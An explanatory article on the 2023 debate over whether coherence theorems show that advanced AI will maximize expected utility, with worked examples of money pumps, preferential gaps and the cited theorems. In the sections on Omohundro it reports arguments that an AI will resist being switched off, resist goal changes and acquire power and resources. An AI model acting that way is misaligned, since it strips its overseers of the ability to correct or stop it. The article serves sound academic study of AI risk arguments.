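# The 2023 dispute over whether coherence theorems support AI risk arguments

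## The coherence argument and the essay that challenged it

The coherence argument concerns how very capable artificial intelligence will behave. Its proponents reason that such a system will not waste the things it wants. They cite theorems in economics and statistics according to which an agent that avoids this kind of waste must in effect be maximizing expected utility, which means choosing as though it scored every outcome on a single scale and sought the highest average score. If they are right, people can know something important about advanced AI before anyone has built it. Many proponents also argued that such a maximizer will tend to gather power and resist shutdown, so the argument became part of the case that AI could be catastrophic for humanity.

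In *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied that the theorems exist. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, answered him in the comments and in later posts and papers. Much of the dispute concerns decision theory's assumption that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or considers them equally good.

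### Preferences and expected utility

Decision theorists describe an agent by its preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A sure thing counts as a lottery with all its probability on one outcome.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes more. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known writers on AI risk, explains the idea with fruit in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose an apple is worth 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take your apple and flip a fair coin, giving you one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for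 keeping the apple. The trade is easy to accept because both outcomes are better than an apple. If tails gives you only one plum, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. An expected utility maximizer still accepts, although half the time it will end up with a plum, which it likes less than the apple it gave away.

An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices can be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted average of a single utility function. The agent doesn't need to have these numbers inside it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If Robert succeeds, an observer can find a price per life that fits his choices, say $500,000. He bought the options that cost less than that per life and refused those that cost more. (The fit is rough when an option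 is too big for the money he has left.) If no price fits, Robert could have saved more people with the same money. He may find pricing a life repugnant and never think of a figure, but his spending still looks like that of someone who has one. People in this dispute mean something like this when they call an agent "representable as maximizing expected utility".

### Dominated strategies and money pumps

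If Robert's spending fits no single price, he is following a dominated strategy. The rest of the argument depends on Thornley's definition of dominance, under which one strategy dominates another when the other is worse in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The notion is attractive because it assumes so little about what the agent wants. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange, which is worse than what she started with if she prefers more apples to fewer, however she values oranges against apples.

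A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it could have had. The textbook example involves circular preferences. In Yudkowsky's version, a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to receive a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. The seller then offers a free swap from pineapple to onion, and another from onion to mushroom. The customer accepts both and ends up with mushroom again, but a penny poorer. A seller who charged a penny for every swap would collect three pennies and could then repeat the cycle.

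No utility function fits this customer's preferences. Onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion, so onion's number would have to be higher than itself. These same circular preferences also cost the customer money. The coherence argument generalizes from cases like this to the claim that every departure from expected utility maximization exposes the agent to some such loss. But circular preferences are a favourable example for that claim, and a different departure might cause no loss.

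Writers use many terms for the loss, including exploitation, Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a net loss to whoever accepts them) and shooting oneself in the foot. Thornley takes these terms to mean roughly the same thing, with exploitation being the case in which someone else gains what the agent gives up.

### Completeness, indifference and preferential gaps

The most important departure here is a failure of completeness, the axiom that for any two options (formally, lotteries), the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

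Thornley argues that an agent can violate Completeness even if it always makes a choice, because it can lack a strict preference between two options in two ways. It may be indifferent, which means that it likes each option at least as much as the other. Or it may have a preferential gap, which means that it does not like either option at least as much as the other. The argument that every agent automatically satisfies Completeness overlooks gaps. It infers that an agent prefers X if it reliably takes X, prefers Y if it reliably takes Y, and is indifferent if it flips a coin or varies its choice. Thornley rejects the last inference because an agent with a gap can also flip a coin when forced to choose, so a single choice does not distinguish a gap from indifference.

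A small change to one of the options does distinguish them. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots, each holding $10. If we add a dollar to one pot, the agent will strictly prefer that pot. If we instead remove a dollar from it, the agent will strictly prefer the other. When an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement or worsening of one, however slight, settles the choice.

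Now suppose the options are a Fabergé egg and the agent's own long-lost wedding album. Again the agent prefers neither. If a dollar is added to the egg, the agent may well still prefer neither, even though it would certainly rather have the egg and the dollar than the egg alone. If it had valued the egg and the album equally, the extra dollar would have made it prefer the egg. This lack of preference survives a slight improvement to one option, so it is a preferential gap, and the agent's preferences are incomplete.

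Most people will recognize this attitude in themselves, but a utility function cannot represent it. The egg and the album would need equal utilities, since the agent prefers neither. The egg with a dollar would have a higher utility than the egg alone, and so a higher utility than the album. The agent would then strictly prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, but by hypothesis it does not. So an agent with even one preferential gap cannot be represented as an expected utility maximizer, and anyone who wants to prove that advanced AI will be one has to show that it will have no gaps. The later argument centres on the separate question of whether gaps leave the agent worse off, as circular preferences do.

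### The argument and how it spread

Thornley sets out the coherence argument in two premises and a conclusion, here in slightly shortened form:

1. There are theorems to the effect that, unless an agent is representable as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

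He traces the claim in premise 1 to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro argued that an AI able to improve itself would converge on the rational agent of economic theory, whatever its initial design. The classic derivations of expected utility, by John von Neumann and his successors, start from axioms that a rational agent is supposed to accept, but it is unclear why an AI that came about in some complicated way should obey them. In a talk that September, Omohundro (2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*) said that a much stronger argument would show that breaking the axioms harms an agent. He therefore recast the theory in terms of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

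In the same talk, Omohundro defended premise 2. He described a male bird that spent a month attacking its own reflection in the bumper of his car. Evolution had not removed this weakness because natural selection removes only the weaknesses that circumstances expose, and shiny bumpers had played no part in the species' history. Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would look for its weaknesses, including ones nobody had yet exploited, and would have an incentive to remove them.

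In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro went on to argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain behavioural tendencies unless something explicitly counteracts them. His favourite example was a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins. It wins none while switched off, so outcomes in which someone switches it off score very low and it acts to prevent them. More matter, energy and computing time would help it win more, so it tries to acquire them. Nobody has to program in either tendency. The programmer sets out to write a chess program, as Omohundro put it, and "the damn thing is trying to protect itself from being shut off". Similarly, later users of the coherence argument typically inferred that expected utility maximizers would look goal-directed, seek power and resources as means to almost any end, and fight attempts to shut them down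 or change their goals.

As the claim travelled, people began to credit it to the original mathematics. In 2007 Omohundro had presented the link between expected utility and vulnerability as his own reformulation of von Neumann. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, he attributed it to the expected utility theorem itself, as von Neumann began it and others extended it. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical look at Omohundro's paper posted on LessWrong, likewise credits the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with demonstrating that others can exploit any agent that does not maximize expected utility. (LessWrong is a discussion forum where much of the early writing on AI alignment appeared.)

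Yudkowsky then wrote the fullest popular statement of the idea, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, in 2017 for Arbital, an online explanatory site, and posted it to LessWrong in May 2019. The essay replaced the single theorem with "a large family of coherence theorems" that all pointed at the same structure, and Yudkowsky cheerfully admitted that he knew less than five per cent of the variants. His worked examples, including the pizza and the fruit, were meant to give a sense of harder results that he named but did not prove. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales traces his own version of the argument to the same sources, Omohundro's two papers and then Yudkowsky's essay. Thornley quotes fourteen posts and papers in an appendix as examples of the claim that coherence theorems exist.

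Some of those fourteen criticized the argument on other grounds. Rohin Shah and Katja Grace had already disagreed over whether expected utility maximization implies anything about goal-directedness, Shah in a post that LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* index dates to December 2018 and Grace in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021).

### Thornley's essay

Thornley, who posts under the name EJT, wrote the essay as part of the Philosophy Fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco. It appeared on LessWrong on the evening of 20 February 2023 and, less than half an hour later, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site about using evidence and reasoning to do good. It drew more than a hundred comments on LessWrong alone.

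He acknowledged that people had challenged and defended the coherence argument in many ways, but as far as he could tell, nobody had denied premise 1. His essay disputes only that premise, and he granted for the sake of argument that advanced AI may well avoid every dominated strategy. He went through the theorems that people cite and reported what each one establishes. He concluded that none of them establishes what premise 1 requires, and wrote that anyone who had looked the theorems up could have caught the error, which had stood for more than a decade.

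Thornley ends the essay by concluding that there are no coherence theorems, and that money-pump arguments don't give much reason to expect advanced artificial agents to be representable as expected utility maximizers. He needs both conclusions because a defender who gives up the word "theorem" can still try to show, axiom by axiom, that an agent with the wrong preferences will trade itself into a loss. Thornley answers that such demonstrations rest on substantive assumptions about how the agent behaves, and that in the case of completeness, the agent can avoid the loss through a simple policy of remembering what it has turned down.

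A reader can check Thornley's claim about theorems against the mathematics once "coherence theorem" is defined. His claim about money pumps is a judgement about machines that do not exist yet, so he qualifies it with the words "much reason".

His conclusions are also narrower than the title suggests. About a year later, Thornley stressed that agents trained in a standard way might still be representable as expected utility maximizers, for reasons unrelated to coherence arguments, and that agents that are not representable in that way can still be dangerous. The essay is therefore no reassurance about AI in general. He cared about the error because he thought researchers who accepted the coherence argument would have dismissed AIs with incomplete preferences as unworkable. He had come to think that training such an AI was a promising way to get one that lets people shut it down.

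## What the cited theorems prove

Premise 1 of the coherence argument requires a theorem showing that an agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay cited Cox's theorem and the complete class theorem as examples of the real mathematics. A reference page titled *Coherence theorems*, which described its list as extremely incomplete, added the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the Dutch book arguments. Thornley covers these four and two more, one by Savage and one by Bolker and Jeffrey. His brief descriptions leave out conditions that appear in standard statements of the results. Most of these omissions make the theorems look stronger than they are, so restoring the missing conditions helps his case.

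### Three representation theorems

A representation theorem starts from preferences that obey certain axioms and establishes that a utility function describes them. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. In the version that Thornley and most textbooks use, there are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or likes Y at least as much as X.
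- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then for any Z and any probability p between 0 and 1, it strictly prefers a lottery giving X with probability p and otherwise Z to one giving Y with probability p and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is good enough for it to prefer the gamble to Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is bad enough for it to prefer Y.

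Under Independence, someone who prefers an apple to an orange must also prefer "heads an apple, tails a plum" to "heads an orange, tails a plum", because the plum is common to both. Continuity rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. Someone who prefers $10 to $5 and $5 to death must accept some tiny risk of death to get $10 instead of $5, much as people accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to save money.

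Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function ranks every lottery by its expected utility. The proof builds that function from the agent's choices. It assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome, say a house, and 0 to the worst, say nothing. To find the utility of the wedding album, it compares the album with a gamble that yields either the house or nothing. The agent takes the gamble if the chance of winning the house is high enough and keeps the album if the chance is low enough. At some probability in between, perhaps 0.3, the agent is indifferent, and that probability is the album's utility.

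Completeness guarantees that at some chance of winning the house, the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the album. That chance is the album's utility. An agent with a preferential gap might take the gamble when the chance is above 0.4, keep the album when it is below 0.2, and have no preference in between. Raising the chance from 0.30 to 0.31 improves the gamble but still doesn't make the agent prefer it, so the agent was not indifferent at 0.30. The same is true throughout the gap, so no number in that range is the album's utility.

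The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve trades or losses. If an agent breaks one of the axioms, the theorem implies that no utility function represents the agent, but it doesn't imply anything about how the agent will fare. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered the axioms open to question. They conceded that a person may be unable to say which of two alternatives he prefers, and remarked that a theory could drop the assumption that he always can, with utility as a list of several numbers instead of one. They also never stated Independence as a separate axiom. Later economists found it implicit in how the original axioms treat indifference, and wrote the four-axiom version.

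Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent knows the probabilities in advance, but a person deciding whether to take an umbrella usually doesn't. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, dealt with that case in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His agent ranks acts without being given any probabilities. An act determines what the agent gets in each possible state of the world. Savage proved that if the ranking satisfies seven postulates, there is a utility function and a probability distribution over the states such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility.

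Some defenders of the coherence argument therefore think that critics of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are criticizing the wrong theorem. Thornley quotes *Things To Take Away From The Essay*, a review of Yudkowsky's essay, which counts the complete class theorem and Savage's theorem among the primary coherence theorems because they derive the agent's probabilities. The reviewer writes that, roughly, these theorems establish that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources. That describes Savage's result poorly. His first postulate is that the agent's ranking of acts is complete and transitive, and he concludes only that a probability function and a utility function exist. His postulate that comes closest to being about loss is the sure-thing principle. Informally, it says that if an agent would prefer one act after learning that an event had happened,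 and also after learning that it hadn't, then the agent prefers that act now. Violating this principle looks foolish, but Savage assumed that the agent satisfies it and didn't try to show what an agent loses by violating it.

Thornley overstates Savage's theorem when he describes it as another "if and only if". One of Savage's postulates requires that, for any strict preference, the agent can divide the world into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing the outcome in any one of them would not overturn that preference. An agent whose only uncertainty is a single coin toss cannot do this if it prefers some outcomes to others, even though it may maximize expected utility. So Savage's postulates are sufficient for expected utility maximization, but not all of them are necessary, although completeness is.

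The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out a different version in the 1960s. Their agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I take the umbrella". The distinctive axiom is that if the agent prefers A to B, and the two cannot both be true, then "A or B" ranks between them. If the ranking is also complete and transitive, and the set of propositions meets some technical conditions, then there are probabilities and utilities such that the agent ranks each proposition by the average utility of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. Thornley gives this theorem two sentences and doesn't mention that the agent treats its own act partly as evidence about the world, or that more than one probability function may fit the same preferences, though neither detail involves a dominated strategy.

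### Omohundro's attempt to do without the axioms

Omohundro's 2007 paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms", a phrase Thornley quotes. If this derivation worked, it would prove the theorem that premise 1 requires. For each of several kinds of choice, Omohundro claimed to show that an agent without vulnerabilities must have preferences that a utility function can represent.

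In the basic case, an agent without vulnerabilities cannot have circular preferences like those of Yudkowsky's pizza customer. Omohundro needed to infer from this that the agent ranks its options on a single scale, and in Thornley's view he did so only by overlooking Completeness.

Suppose the customer prefers onion to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, but has a preferential gap between onion and mushroom. These preferences contain no circle, but they aren't transitive, because transitivity would require a preference for onion over mushroom. The absence of circles (acyclicity) is therefore weaker than transitivity, and Thornley argues that Omohundro confused the two. Thornley also says Omohundro wrongly assumed that any transitive ranking puts everything in a single order. The agent with the egg and the wedding album has transitive preferences, but its gap keeps them from forming a single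 order. Without a separate argument that gaps of this kind make an agent vulnerable, the derivation doesn't reach expected utility.

The second error Thornley finds concerns Continuity, which Omohundro also left out. An agent might compare options first by the expected number of lives saved and use expected dollars only to break ties. It would never give up even the smallest chance of saving a life for any sum of money, so it violates Continuity and no single real-valued utility function represents it. But its preferences are complete and transitive, and it can choose the plan that comes out best on lives and then on money. A plan that did worse in some possible case and better in none would score lower, so the agent wouldn't choose it, and the pizza seller couldn't exploit the agent. Avoiding vulnerabilities in Omohundro's sense therefore doesn't seem to require Continuity.

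For choices with known probabilities, Omohundro offered what he called a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green. Thornley found Omohundro's version too quick to follow, so he went back to Green's. Green assumed three of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and tried to support only the fourth, Independence, so a variant of his argument could establish at most that one axiom. Green described his result as "only a qualified bolstering" of the case for Independence.

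### Dutch books and Cox's theorem

The Dutch book arguments do end in a loss. They concern an agent's credences, or degrees of belief, and Thornley lists two of them.

One theorem leads to the conclusion that credences must obey the laws of probability. Suppose a gambler is 40 per cent confident that the horse Ajax will win a race, 30 per cent confident that Bess will, and 60 per cent confident that one of them will. Since both cannot win, the last figure should be 70. The gambler is willing to buy or sell a ticket paying $1 on any of these events at a price that matches his confidence. A bookmaker sells him a ticket on Ajax for 40 cents and one on Bess for 30, and buys from him a ticket on "Ajax or Bess" for 60. The gambler is now down 10 cents, and he stays down 10 cents whatever the result. If either horse wins, he collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another, and if neither wins,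 no more money moves.

The other Dutch book argument concerns how credences change. Conditionalization is the rule that an agent who learns a fact should adopt the credences it already had on the supposition that the fact was true. Suppose a gambler thinks a wet track as likely as a dry one and is 60 per cent confident that Ajax will win if the track is wet, but plans to drop to 40 per cent if he learns that it is wet. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Ajax wins on a wet track and is refunded if the track is dry. If the track turns out wet, he will sell the ticket back for 40 cents, losing 20. The bookmaker also offers him an even-money bet of 10 cents that the track will be wet, which he accepts. On a wet track he loses 20 cents and wins 10, and on a dry track he gets his refund and loses 10, so he is again 10 cents worse off either way.

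Thornley sets these results aside because they restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The egg-and-album agent could have perfect credences about everything, update them correctly, and still have the gap in its preferences that rules out a utility function.

His summary is right about the conclusions but passes over a premise. A Dutch book works only on someone who will buy or sell any bet at the same fair price, and who accepts a package of bets whenever each of them seems fair. That premise is about preferences, and it is close to assuming that they are complete. Suppose instead that the gambler will buy a ticket on Ajax for up to 35 cents but won't sell one for less than 45, with spreads of 25 to 35 for Bess and 55 to 75 for "Ajax or Bess". Between the two prices he would rather not trade. If the bookmaker now gets him to buy the two separate tickets and sell the combined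 one, he pays 60 cents and receives at least 75. If the bookmaker reverses the trades, he receives at least 80 and pays no more than 55. The trick fails in both directions. (The argument about updating has a further requirement, that the gambler should settle on a rule in advance, since a bookmaker cannot build the trap around a change of mind nobody could foresee.)

Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, does not involve bets. Cox supposed that a reasoner assigns each proposition a real number representing its plausibility. The plausibility of "not B" should depend only on that of B, and the plausibility of "B and C" should depend only on that of B and that of C if B were true. A reasoner can join three propositions by combining the first two and then adding the third, or by combining the last two and then adding the first. Both methods produce the same statement,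 so they must give it the same plausibility. With suitable smoothness conditions, the only ways of combining numbers that meet this requirement are multiplication and rescaled versions of it. One can therefore rescale the plausibilities so that they obey the ordinary rules of probability.

Thornley describes the assumptions of Cox's theorem only as "a certain set of axioms". This is terse but prudent, because mathematicians have found counterexamples to loose statements of the theorem, and repairing it requires an extra condition on how many different degrees of plausibility there are. The important point for premise 1 is that Cox said nothing about preferences or about losing anything. He also began by assigning every proposition a real number, which already makes any two beliefs comparable.

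### The complete class theorem

Only one of the six results both mentions dominance and constrains what the agent chooses, which makes it the strongest candidate for premise 1.

| Result | Taken for granted | Conclusion | Loss or dominance? | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Known probabilities; the four axioms | Some utility function ranks lotteries by expected utility | No | Preferences |
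| Savage | A complete and transitive ranking of acts; six more postulates | Probabilities and utilities that fit the ranking | No | Preferences, and through them beliefs |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | A complete and transitive ranking of propositions; technical conditions | Probabilities and utilities, not always unique | No | Preferences, and through them beliefs |
| Dutch books | One fair price for each bet, matching the agent's credence | A sure loss for credences that break the probability laws, or that change by a rule other than conditionalization | Yes | Beliefs |
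| Cox | Plausibility as a real number; consistency conditions | Plausibilities are probabilities on another scale | No | Beliefs |
| Complete class | A numerical payoff for each policy in each state | Undominated policies maximize expected payoff for some prior | Yes | Choice of policy |

Abraham Wald, a statistician, proved the theorem in the 1940s while studying how to act on data. In his setup, a decision-maker does not know which of several states the world is in. It makes an observation, then acts, and the payoff depends on the action and the true state. A policy (Wald's term was "decision function") specifies an action for every possible observation. Wald wanted to know which policies are worth considering. He called a class of policies "complete", in a sense unrelated to the Completeness axiom, if every policy outside the class is dominated by one inside it.

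A street trader must decide what to stock before knowing the weather. Umbrellas bring in 4 on a wet day and nothing on a dry one, written (4,0). Sunglasses bring in (0,4), and newspapers (1,1). Neither umbrellas nor sunglasses dominate newspapers, because each does worse than newspapers in one kind of weather. But the trader could toss a coin, stocking umbrellas on heads and sunglasses on tails. In either kind of weather, this brings in 4 half the time and nothing the other half. The coin toss therefore averages (2,2), which dominates newspapers.

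Expected utility also rules out newspapers. Let p be the trader's prior, the probability she gives to a wet day before making any observation. Umbrellas have an expected payoff of 4p, sunglasses 4(1 − p) and newspapers 1. For newspapers to be the best choice, 4p must be no more than 1, so p is at most a quarter. But 4(1 − p) must also be no more than 1, so p is at least three-quarters. No prior satisfies both conditions, so newspapers, the only dominated item on the list, are also the only item that is not the best choice under any prior.

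The same holds if the trader can make an observation first. Suppose a forecast is right three times in four, whether or not it rains. If she stocks umbrellas when it predicts rain and sunglasses when it doesn't, her expected payoffs are (3,3). This policy is undominated, and it is the best one for any prior probability of rain between a quarter and three-quarters. A trader who has a prior in that range and updates by conditionalization will follow the forecast, because it is strong enough evidence to outweigh her prior.

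A graph of the case without a forecast helps show why this always works. Each policy is a point, with its wet-day payoff on the horizontal axis and its dry-day payoff on the vertical. Umbrellas, sunglasses and newspapers are the corners of a triangle, and the trader can reach any point inside it by mixing them with suitable odds. A policy that dominated another would lie above it, to its right, or both. If a policy is undominated, such as the coin toss at (2,2), no part of the triangle lies in that region.

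A theorem guarantees that a straight line can separate two convex regions that don't overlap. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) Here the line is x + y = 4, which runs from (4,0) to (0,4), where x is the wet-day payoff and y the dry-day payoff. Improvements must lie on the far side of the line, so neither x nor y can have a negative weight in its equation. Rescaling the weights, here 1 and 1, to add up to 1 gives a half and a half, which are the trader's prior probabilities for wet and dry. Every available policy lies on or below the line, so none has a higher expected payoff under that prior than the coin toss. If sunglasses had brought in only 2, the line would have been x + 2y = 4, and the prior a third for wet and two-thirds for dry. With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent in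 higher dimensions.

The construction fails for newspapers, as it should. The region above and to the right of (1,1) contains (2,2), which is also in the triangle, so no line can separate that region from the triangle.

As Thornley states the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for a prior that gives every state a positive probability. This is true when there are finitely many states and finitely many policies to mix, as there are for the trader, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose there are two states and the available payoffs fill a quarter of a circle, bounded by the two axes and an arc from (1,0) to (0,1). Nothing dominates the policy at (1,0), but it maximizes expected utility only if the prior gives the second state zero probability. With any positive probability, a point slightly further along the arc has higher expected utility. Wald also needed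 further technical conditions for infinitely many states.

A more important simplification is in the theorem's assumptions. Thornley's version requires the agent's preferences over actions within each set of circumstances to be complete and transitive. Those two axioms only rank the actions, and the proof needs more than a ranking. On a wet day, the coin toss pays either 4 or nothing, while newspapers reliably bring in 1. To say that the coin toss is better, one has to assume that the trader values an even chance of 4 or nothing at exactly 2. She must therefore already maximize expected utility whenever she knows the odds, which brings in Independence and Continuity too. A trader who judged every gamble by its worst result would prefer newspapers in both kinds of weather and would not think she had lost anything by stocking them. So Wald's proof starts from something like the von Neumann–Morgenstern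 theorem within each state and adds the set of weights across states.

Even an agent that meets these conditions can avoid dominated policies without acting on its actual beliefs. Suppose the trader is 99 per cent sure of rain but stocks sunglasses. By her own estimate, the expected payoff is 0.04, against 3.96 for umbrellas. Her policy is still undominated, because nothing else pays 4 on a dry day, and an observer can represent her as maximizing expected utility by attributing to her a confidence in sunshine that she doesn't have. The requirement to avoid dominated policies also excludes few policies if there are enough possible states. If we add a third state, a day of sensational news on which newspapers bring in 10 and nothing else sells, newspapers become undominated too.

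The dispute has mostly been about the more basic requirement that the payoffs be numbers at all. When Yudkowsky pressed Thornley in the comments on how an agent could escape the theorem, Thornley described one that strictly prefers A to a slightly worse version of it, A−, and has a preferential gap between each of these and B. He then went through the proof to show where it breaks down:

1. Without Completeness, there is no real-valued utility function.
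2. Without a real-valued utility function, we cannot write the agent's policy as a list of numbers, one for each state.
3. Without such a list, we cannot write an equation for a hyperplane that separates the available policies from those that would dominate the agent's policy.
4. Without that equation, we cannot read off a probability distribution under which the agent's policy maximizes expected utility.

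The graph's axes cannot represent some agents' preferences. Suppose that on a wet day one policy gets the agent the Fabergé egg, another the egg and a dollar, and a third the wedding album. The egg with the dollar has to go further to the right than the egg alone. If the agent has no preference between the album and either of the others, the album should go neither to the left nor to the right of either, and no point on a line meets that condition. Since the policies have no positions, there are no regions for a hyperplane to separate. Other mathematicians have proved a different theorem, which represents agents of this kind by several utility functions at once rather than by one.

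Dominance still applies to such an agent. If two policies differ only on wet days, when one yields the egg and the other yields the egg and a dollar, the second dominates the first. We can therefore ask whether an agent with gaps will end up following dominated policies, but Wald's proof cannot answer this because it requires outcomes to have numerical values.

Cole Wyeth objected in 2024 that completeness is the weakest assumption one could ask for. Every theorem has to assume something, and his objection has some force in Wald's setting, where the agent needs only a way of valuing results once the state is settled. It needs no prior opinion about how likely the states are, or about how to trade a good result in one against a bad result in another. But an assumption that looks weak can still exclude many possible preferences. One commenter on Thornley's essay pointed out that complete preferences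 are a small part of all the preferences an agent might have. An agent could have 6,942 different sets of transitive preferences over five outcomes, and only 541 of them are complete. These counts don't show which preferences an advanced AI would have, since training or reflection might favour complete ones.

Wyeth's point also supports premise 1 less than it supports the theorem. A statistician who wants a good decision procedure can stipulate numerical payoffs, but someone predicting what a machine will be like can't stipulate Completeness, because an agent that lacks it is a counterexample to the prediction. Thornley replied to Yudkowsky that Completeness would have to be justified some other way, and Yudkowsky tried to justify it, along with Transitivity, with money-pump arguments.

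## Two meanings of "coherence theorem"

Many of the first replies to Thornley's essay were about its title. Commenters objected that the theorems he discussed are real and plainly concern coherence, and Thornley answered that he had never denied it. The two sides were using "coherence theorem" in different senses. Once they realized this, some of them found they agreed about the mathematics.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

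In the second sentence of his essay, Thornley defined a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Adele Lopez called this a bad definition in the LessWrong comments. She preferred one from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, according to which, if you are "not shooting yourself in the foot in sense X", others can view you as having "coherence property Y". She thought it significant that this definition isn't fully formal and that people have to judge for themselves what counts as shooting yourself in the foot.

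The broad definition covers many more theorems. In the Dutch book theorem, X could be accepting bets that guarantee a loss, and Y could be having credences that obey the laws of probability. It is therefore a coherence theorem in Lopez's sense but not in Thornley's, because its conclusion is about beliefs rather than preferences.

A commenter called harfe found the title "click-baity", having assumed that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would count as a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that his full claim was too long for a title, and that he hadn't expected anyone to think he was denying the existence of famous theorems. Someone on the EA Forum suggested "You don't need to maximise utility to avoid domination". That title is short enough, but it claims that some non-maximizers do escape domination, whereas Thornley's title claims only that no theorem rules this out.

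Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked whose definition of "coherence theorem" Thornley was using, since a web search for it found only Thornley's own post. Thornley replied that his more important point was that the word doesn't matter, because premise 1 of the coherence argument is false whatever people call the theorems. He also said his usage is standard and offered eight quotations to support this.

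Yudkowsky's essay supports both sides on the question of usage. It is the source of the broad definition. But Yudkowsky also considers behaviour that fits no expected utilities, and infers from "the general idea behind coherence theorems" that it ought to correspond to a dominated strategy somehow. The broad definition doesn't justify that inference, because property Y could be much weaker than maximizing expected utility, so he needed the kind of theorem Thornley was looking for.

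### Representation theorems

Yudkowsky objected instead that Thornley didn't seem to realize that representation theorems and coherence theorems are different. He then tried to supply the missing coherence theorem by adding money pumps to the complete class theorem.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) defines a representation theorem as one of the form "behaviour satisfies these axioms if and only if some objective can rationalize it", where the objective might be a utility function, a probability measure or both. The name comes from mathematics more generally, where, according to *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), it means representing a structure from one setting inside a structure from another. A coherence theorem, in the sense Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind, attaches a penalty to incoherence, whereas neither description of a representation theorem involves a penalty.

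By that test, the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems are representation theorems, and the Dutch book theorems are coherence theorems. The complete class theorem is arguably both, since it uses priors to represent the undominated policies. But this classification puts Yudkowsky closer to Thornley than to Habryka and harfe, who took von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to be a coherence theorem. It is also unclear what Thornley had failed to realize. He had called Savage's result a representation theorem and set it aside because it does not mention dominated strategies. He objected that other people cite representation theorems as if they came with a penalty.

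### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley was willing to let Lopez keep her definition and fill in X and Y however she liked, but he predicted that either no such theorem would exist or the theorem couldn't play its part in the coherence argument. Habryka said that this "seems totally fine". He argued that a term like "coherence theorem" names a rough category, and that its definition shouldn't guarantee that the arguments people build on it are valid. Thornley replied that it is not fine for the argument if every reading of a premise makes it either false or unable to support the conclusion.

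Habryka is right about the term "coherence theorem", but Thornley's point still stands because it is about the argument for AI risk. That argument needs the premise that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility follows a dominated strategy of some kind, and none of the cited theorems establishes this. The theorem about sure-loss bets is true but covers only beliefs. The complete class theorem is also true, but it assumes that every outcome already has a numerical payoff, so it doesn't apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

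One reading fits the dilemma less neatly because it puts the argument's weak point in premise 2. Suppose we count any violation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as shooting yourself in the foot. Premise 1 is then true, and the conclusion follows if premise 2 uses the phrase in the same sense. But premise 2 now claims that advanced AI will satisfy Completeness and the other axioms, which is what the argument was supposed to show. The original premise 2 was attractive because an agent that wastes what it wants is failing by its own standards, but an agent that has no preference between an egg and an album isn't obviously failing at anything.

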